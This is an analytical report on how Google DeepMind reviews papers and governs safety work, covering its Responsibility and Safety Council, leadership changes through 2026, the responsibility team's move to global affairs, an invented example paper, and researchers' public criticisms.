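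Moving researchers to product work can reduce publication even if no reviewer blocks a paper, because they have less time to write. One former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Nolan also cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that the lab had reassigned most of the AlphaFold 2 paper's authors over the previous year. Some moved to genomics or fusion, where they may publish as much as before, and others moved to projects related to Gemini.

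### Koray Kavukcuoglu and the Gemini leads

Koray Kavukcuoglu leads the development of Gemini and, since August 2026, has led the whole lab. He has worked with Hassabis for more than 13 years, and he co-wrote DeepMind's 2022 post on how its review committee handled AlphaFold, so he knows the lab's review system well. He became DeepMind's chief technology officer and later also became Google's chief AI architect. In 2025 he moved from London to Google's headquarters in California, where he works on Gemini with Google co-founder Sergey Brin, according to Insider.gr's *Google*.

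Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026) gives his latest title as senior vice president. He remains chief AI architect and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves*, Jungco wrote that some leaders at Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to businesses, saw the appointment as good for commercialisation. She added that he was already involved in connecting the lab's research to that business.

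Kavukcuoglu therefore has a clear reason to keep some results from competitors, and as head of the lab he can presumably stop any paper by its employees. But there is no public report that he wrote the 2025 rules or held up a particular paper, or that Gemini's leads have a formal vote on what the lab publishes.

Still, the Gemini leads probably have some influence. They know better than anyone which techniques their rivals have not yet discovered, so a company that embargoes papers for strategic reasons would naturally ask them. But they also benefit if a paper about Gemini's failings stays private. Google could let them identify trade secrets and leave decisions about papers that criticize Gemini to somebody else, but it isn't publicly known whether it does.

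In his August announcement with Pichai, Hassabis wrote that Gemini had been "in good hands" with Kavukcuoglu and the other leads for some time, and that he would continue to advise them. If the council and the Gemini team took a dispute about a paper to the head of the lab, that person would now also be the one running Gemini.

### Whether an author can appeal

There is no publicly known way to appeal a decision about a paper, and Google DeepMind mentions none in its description of the council. Google has advertised for a strategist who would present projects to the council and help to "navigate governance considerations". This might mean helping authors argue with the council, or only helping them with its procedures.

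Google said in 2026 that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels, according to IBTimes UK. If an author used these channels to complain about the council, the complaint might go to leaders who sit on it.

Andreas Kirsch, one of the researchers who resigned over military work, formally objected to the lifetime ban on criticism in September 2026. He did so through a protected disclosure, a kind of complaint that British law shields, and has said that nothing changed. Weeks later, after he and a colleague had gone public, Google changed its terms for new hires. The company may have been planning this already, and his complaint was about a contract, not a paper. But the lab's promise to release AlphaFold 3's code also followed publicity.

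Google could withdraw its employees' names from a paper written with people outside the company, as Gebru's was, but the outside co-authors might still publish it. The lab's 2025 agreement with the UK AI Security Institute provides for joint reports and publications, and the lab's researchers have worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Contracts can limit partners' freedom to publish by giving a company the right to review joint work, but Isaac and Larter do not describe the terms of the agreement with the institute.

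### One invented paper and its possible reviewers

The following paper is invented. A team at the lab finds a way to train a protein model for a third of the usual cost. To show that the model works, they use it to redesign a known toxin, and discover that safety checks at companies that make DNA to order would not detect the new versions. They want to publish both findings in one paper, without releasing the model. The company has documented some steps of the review such a paper would go through, journalists have reported others, and the rest are unknown.

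The lab's ethics and safety staff might be the first to see a project. According to Google's adverts, they lead reviews and present projects to the council. It is unknown whether they have to see a paper that comes without a model release.

If the project reached the council, members might recommend removing the toxin designs and warning the DNA companies before publication. The council's role in evaluating research and giving advice is documented, but whether the authors could ignore that advice is unknown. The lab has previously withheld parts of its genetics model AlphaMissense for safety, although the public account credits reviewers other than the council. The AGI Safety Council might also be interested if the toxin could cause extreme harm, but its role in reviewing papers is unknown.

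If Google's company-wide reviewers still read the lab's papers, they would then look for trade secrets. They might also treat the toxin as a sensitive topic, although it is not among the subjects that Reuters listed in 2020. Fudzilla reported that a Google executive told staff in 2021 that most papers would not need extra vetting. A paper on toxins would be a reasonable exception. These reports describe Google as a whole in 2020 and 2021, and it is unknown whether the same practices apply to the lab today.

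The cheaper training method would attract a different objection, because it would be very valuable to Google's rivals if it also worked on language models. The paper would then be an obvious candidate for the reported six-month embargo, but it is unknown who would impose the embargo or whether the Gemini leads would have a say. Someone might also ask the authors to wait until Gemini was using the method, as Google's reported 2023 rule would have required, but it is unknown whether that rule is still in force or ever applied to the lab.

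The Launch Review forum would probably not be involved, because its documented role is to approve model releases and the team is not releasing a model.

These reviews could easily conflict. The DNA companies need to know quickly about the gap in their checks, but a six-month embargo on the whole paper would delay this unless the lab told them privately. The authors could publish a careful account of the toxin finding at once and hold back the training method. But then they could not fully explain how they had built the model, and other scientists might complain, as they did about AlphaFold 3. If the authors instead cut the toxin finding and kept the training method, the company might embargo what was left.

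If the shortened paper came out six months later with a note that the authors had removed some material for safety reasons, most readers would assume the delay was for safety reasons too. The authors would know it wasn't, but those with the older British contracts might be afraid to say so.

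## How the council's place in the company has changed since 2023

In 2023 and 2024 Google moved many of its responsibility staff closer to the people who build its models. In 2026 it decided to move about 90 of them away again. Most of what is known about these changes concerns teams and executives, not the Responsibility and Safety Council, so outsiders have to infer how the changes affected the council.

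### The merger and the council's new name

In his April 2023 memo to the merged lab, Hassabis announced only one new body, the Scientific Board. Kavukcuoglu would lead it and choose its members with Hassabis, Legg, Jeff Dean and senior researcher Zoubin Ghahramani. This gave Kavukcuoglu a formal say in the direction of the lab's research more than three years before he took charge of the lab. Hassabis did not mention in the memo a group that would review the ethics or safety of that research.

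The earliest known public mention of the council by its present name came on 27 October 2023, in Google DeepMind's answer to the British government. Ibrahim had talked to TNW about the older committee in June, so the company probably changed the name between June and October.

The merger probably changed the reviewers' situation more than the new name did. DeepMind's committee had reviewed the work of a lab that kept its distance from Google's products, whereas the council reviewed the work of the lab building Gemini. The council's members were senior leaders from across that lab, so some may have been responsible for meeting Gemini's deadlines. Reviewers and researchers had already been colleagues before the merger, but both were now much closer to Google's business.

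Before the merger, Google Brain researchers' projects went to a central Google team for ethical review. Afterward, their projects came under a council in their own lab, which may have brought the researchers closer to their reviewers.

### Responsible AI staff join the lab in 2024

In April 2024 Google moved the Responsible AI teams in Google Research into Google DeepMind. Pichai told employees in *Building for our AI future* that he wanted these teams "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". In the same note, he announced that Google Research's remaining model-building teams would also move to Google DeepMind. Google Research kept its work on computing systems, the foundations of machine learning, and applied science.

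Pichai's argument is understandable, since somebody who works near the developers can learn about a problem while it is still easy to fix. But reviewers and developers may end up with the same boss, who can tell the reviewers to stop holding up the developers. Reviewers may also find it harder to be blunt with people they see every day and depend on for information.

Google put only some of its responsibility staff in the lab. Pichai wrote that it had recently moved other teams to its central Trust and Safety department, where it was investing more in AI testing. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* reported both moves. Pichai was also standardising the requirements for launching AI features. He expected the changes to clarify who was responsible for what and to improve communication between the people working on models and those working on products.

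The note does not mention the council or the review of papers. But the council was supposed to evaluate the lab's research, which now included the newcomers' work on bias and other harms. Before the move, their papers would have gone through Google's company-wide review. It is not publicly known whether the council took over any of that reviewing, or how many of the newcomers later joined Helen King's responsibility team.

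Later in 2024, the team behind the Gemini app also joined the lab, according to The Decoder's *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind*. Hassabis was then in charge of the research, the models, the app and many of the people who reviewed all three for harm. Reviewers were probably closer in the organization to the people they reviewed than at any other time.

### A new head of the lab in August 2026

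On 5 August 2026 Pichai and Hassabis told staff that Hassabis would stop running the lab from day to day. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and he continues to run Isomorphic Labs, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*. Kavukcuoglu took over the lab, but nobody became chief executive. Jeff Dean, the lab's chief scientist, left to start a company with three other Google veterans.

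In a social media post quoted by Deccan Chronicle, Hassabis explained that he wanted to focus on long-term strategy and scientific breakthroughs. Three of the lab's engineers, speaking anonymously in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), saw a loss of independence. They said that without its own chief executive, the lab was being partly absorbed into the rest of Google. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

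A Google spokesperson told Nolan that power was not shifting to California and that much of the lab's leadership would stay in London. The spokesperson also said the lab would keep its own leadership and its autonomy in research. Autonomy in research could mean freedom to choose projects, freedom to publish the results, or both. A lab could largely choose its own projects and still need the parent company's permission to publish every paper.

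Two sources told Reuters that employees learned at a staff meeting on 6 August that some teams would move from the lab to corporate Google (*Race to regain AI model supremacy*, The Business Times). Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said at the meeting that day-to-day work at the lab would not change. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the restructuring.

Reuters also reported in 2025 that Hassabis worked against some plans that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, though his allies at Google denied that he neglected the business. If Reuters was right, the council lost a lab head who sometimes put commercial interests second. But nobody has reported that he ever supported the council in a dispute with a product team, and the embargo on strategic papers began while he was chief executive.

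### The responsibility team's move to global affairs

In late August the Wall Street Journal reported that the responsibility team would be among the teams leaving DeepMind. It would join global affairs, the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy. The Journal's reporter, Erin Woo, had seen the internal email announcing the move, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). Google planned to complete the move in early September.

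The team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and studies how chatbots affect their users. It is separate from the council, although King leads the team and was co-chair of the council in March. No known report of the move describes what would happen to the council.

Members of the team worried they would become less independent and see less of what Gemini's developers were doing. This could stop them from asking the right research questions, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. They also feared they would be worse at detecting threats, and DIGITIMES specifically mentions cybersecurity threats in new models. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in the lab, but Google refused.

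Google replied that it has many teams working on safety, and that its responsibility teams could contribute more to the safety of its models and products if they were closer together, according to Blueprint for Free Speech. King gave more specific assurances, which the Russian technology site iXBT relayed from a Quartz report. She said the team's work would not change, and that it would keep its staffing level and its access to the lab and computing power. She also said publishing research outside the company would remain important and have the company's support.

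Google's plan has some merit, because a team that tests for nuclear or biological risks needs to talk to governments, which global affairs does every day. TecnoAndroid's *Google sposta 90 dipendenti del team AI responsabile* pointed out that discussions of model safety often end up with regulators. It added that Google was moving the team intact, which suggests that its duties would survive. But it noted that the team would be further from the people who build the models and closer to those who have to defend them to the authorities.

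The team had not been entirely separate from lobbying before. As chief operating officer, Ibrahim oversaw the lab's ethics and responsibility work as well as its legal, communications and government relations staff, according to the Milken Institute's profile of her. The difference then was that she worked for the lab and also chaired its council.

Google made a similar move in 2022, when it put the Responsible Innovation team into the compliance unit of global affairs. Google said this would make governance more centralised across its products, and some of the team's members were worried then too, according to WIRED. Google split that team up less than two years later. This doesn't mean the responsibility team will also be split up, but its members had a precedent for their concern.

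### Whether the move makes the team less independent

Independence involves at least four things, and a reviewer can have some of them without the others:

- a separate reporting line, so that the reviewer does not answer to the person whose work is under review
- access to the models, data and people that the reviewer needs to find problems
- security of post, so that an unwelcome finding does not cost the reviewer their job or their team
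- the power to publish findings without needing the consent of the people they embarrass

An outside academic who studies Gemini doesn't depend on Gemini's managers for a job or for permission to publish, but can usually see only what Google releases to the public. A safety researcher on the Gemini team can see far more, but depends on those managers for both.

The team's move to global affairs has an advantage that the staff's objections tend to obscure. If the team had stayed, it would have been part of an organisation run by Kavukcuoglu, who is also responsible for releasing Gemini. It no longer has to answer to him. Companies often keep auditors outside the departments they audit for the same reason.

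But global affairs has its own interest in what the team finds, because its lobbyists have to persuade lawmakers that Google's products are safe, and a worrying test result makes this harder. The team would become more independent of Gemini's developers but less independent of the people who look after Google's public position. Which change matters more depends on the finding, since developers have more reason to resist a result that would delay a launch and lobbyists have more reason to resist one that would appear in a newspaper.

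The staff's case is strongest on access. Suppose Gemini's developers are working on a voice that remembers a user's worries between conversations. A researcher who hears about it early can design a study to test whether lonely users come to depend on it. If she hears only when the finished model arrives for testing, she may have a few weeks for a study that needs several months. King's promise of access to the lab and its computers would let her run the tests, but it does not guarantee that anyone will tell her what to test for. Researchers often learn this informally from colleagues.

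Other safety teams may make up for some of this. Teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security are staying in the lab, according to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*. The article is a short summary without named sources, so it is weak evidence. If it is right, the lab would still have safety researchers close to Gemini, but they would answer to Gemini's leader.

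The evidence on the reviewers' job security is mixed. Google is keeping the whole team, and King said its size would not change. Refusing transfers can also be defended, because the team might be left with few people if everyone who disliked the move could leave. But the refusals show that the reviewers had little control over where they worked. It is not publicly known whether they have special protection from dismissal, or who in global affairs would decide their pay and promotion.

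The lab's London employees made another attempt to gain some protection in May 2026, when they launched a bid for union recognition. Nolan describes it as the first formal attempt to unionise at a leading AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. The staff were mainly concerned about military work, but a recognised union could also help a reviewer in trouble over a report.

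On publication, the team has little beyond King's assurance. She did not promise that researchers could publish whatever they found, and supporting publication in general does not rule out stopping a particular paper. If the study of lonely users found that the new voice made them lonelier, the paper would embarrass Google, and its authors would work in the department that has to answer lawmakers' questions about it. In 2020 Google told researchers to consult its policy staff before starting work on sensitive topics. After the move, the responsibility team's researchers and Google's policy staff would be in the same organisation.

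None of this shows that global affairs would suppress the paper. The department could decide that publishing bad news makes Google more credible with governments. Outsiders could begin to judge by watching whether the team publishes results unfavourable to Gemini after the move. But they would struggle to interpret a change in the number of papers without knowing what the team published before and what it wanted to publish.

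### The council's two chairs

The latest known description of the council, on Google DeepMind's web page in March 2026, predates the reorganisation. The jobs or teams of both chairs it names have since changed. It is not publicly known whether they still chair the council, who would replace them, or who the council reports to.

Royle (2026) describes Ibrahim's move to the new post of chief AI readiness officer as a promotion in *Google DeepMind’s chief AI exec started out detasseling corn in Indiana*. She now helps to prepare the world for more capable AI and leads teams that work with industry, schools, governments and charities, according to Team4Tech's *Chief AI Readiness Officer, Google DeepMind*. These duties are external, whereas her old job also included chairing the lab's responsibility work across departments, according to the World Economic Forum's profile.

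King's team is moving to global affairs. If she goes with it and remains co-chair, the council would have one chair from outside the lab and another whose main job is external relations. Both would be further from the researchers whose work they review, and they might judge a Gemini project more freely because neither would be responsible for delivering it.

Their advice might also be easier to ignore, especially if Kavukcuoglu disagreed with it. The council's influence probably depends on its members' seniority, and the two executives no longer manage any part of the lab's research or operations.

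It is also unclear where the council would get its evidence. In 2023 the staff who wrote the ethics and safety assessments worked in the lab. If they are among the 90 people moving, the council would rely on assessments from another part of Google. Those assessments could be more candid about Gemini, or less informed about it, for the same reasons that apply to the team's own research.

Google may instead have appointed new chairs from the lab's research leadership, which would keep the council close to the research but put reviewers and researchers under the same head again. It could also have merged the council into a company-wide body. Some version of the council probably continues, because the company kept the reviews going through the 2023 merger and the transfers of 2024. But this is a guess from past behaviour, and even if the council has survived, its influence may have changed.

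### Turner's and Kirsch's criticisms

In 2026 two of the lab's researchers publicly criticised how Google makes ethical decisions. Alex Turner published an account of his resignation, and Andreas Kirsch commented on the Pentagon deal. Turner's argument applies to internal review in general, but neither his account nor Kirsch's known remarks are about the council.

Both objected to Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which allowed the American military to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 Google employees later signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. According to Nolan, Kirsch, a research scientist, called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words", meaning that their wording allowed everything they were supposed to prevent. He also wrote that he was "incredibly ashamed" to be associated with the lab over the decision.

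Turner resigned in June after more than two years on the lab's AI safety team. Before the deal, he had written a 25-page proposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms. He says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees gave it an initial review, but the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later, Turner learned from a group chat that Google had signed the deal.

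In his essay about this experience, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Turner calls the lab a failed experiment in corporate governance. He mainly argues against the idea that ethical people can restrain a company by having a seat at the table, which Hassabis had said he wanted so that he could help decide safety issues when they came up. According to Turner, the Pentagon contract was about as clear a test as Gemini would ever face, and it included no binding concession to employees with ethical concerns. He concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that "cannot be quietly dissolved" and eventually legislation.

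If Turner is right, the council has a serious weakness. Its members are executives who have a say in the company's decisions, and Google has published nothing that would stop it from dissolving the council or replacing them. Turner's account of the proposal does not mention the council, even though the council is supposed to review the lab's projects and collaborations. It may have had no role because the contract was Google's and not the lab's, or it may have given advice that Turner never heard about.

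He concedes that Hassabis's presence may have prevented something worse, and he is guessing when he writes that Jeff Dean never threatened to leave over the deal. A single contract with a powerful government is also a poor guide to ordinary reviews. Refusing the Pentagon could have badly harmed Google, as it did Anthropic, whereas asking an author to remove a dangerous protocol from a paper does it almost no harm. The council might therefore be quite effective with papers even if it could not have stopped the contract.

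Binding contracts can also fail. Turner cites Hassabis's statement that the 2014 agreement to sell DeepMind to Google barred military and intelligence uses of its technology. If so, DeepMind joined Google with one of the protections Turner now recommends. Such a promise is hard to enforce once the buyer controls both parties, so the independent auditor is probably the more useful part of his proposal. The council has no known members from outside Google.

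### The DeepMind Institute

In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, with Shane Legg as managing editor. A managing editor normally decides what a publication prints and how to improve it, but it is unclear from Legg's title whether he can publish a paper that the council or Google's lawyers have objected to. He also leads the AGI Safety Council, so he could be both the editor and a senior safety adviser for a paper on extreme risks. This might help a cautious paper get published, since Legg would understand why it mattered, but it would be less helpful to an author whose paper criticised the AGI Safety Council's advice.
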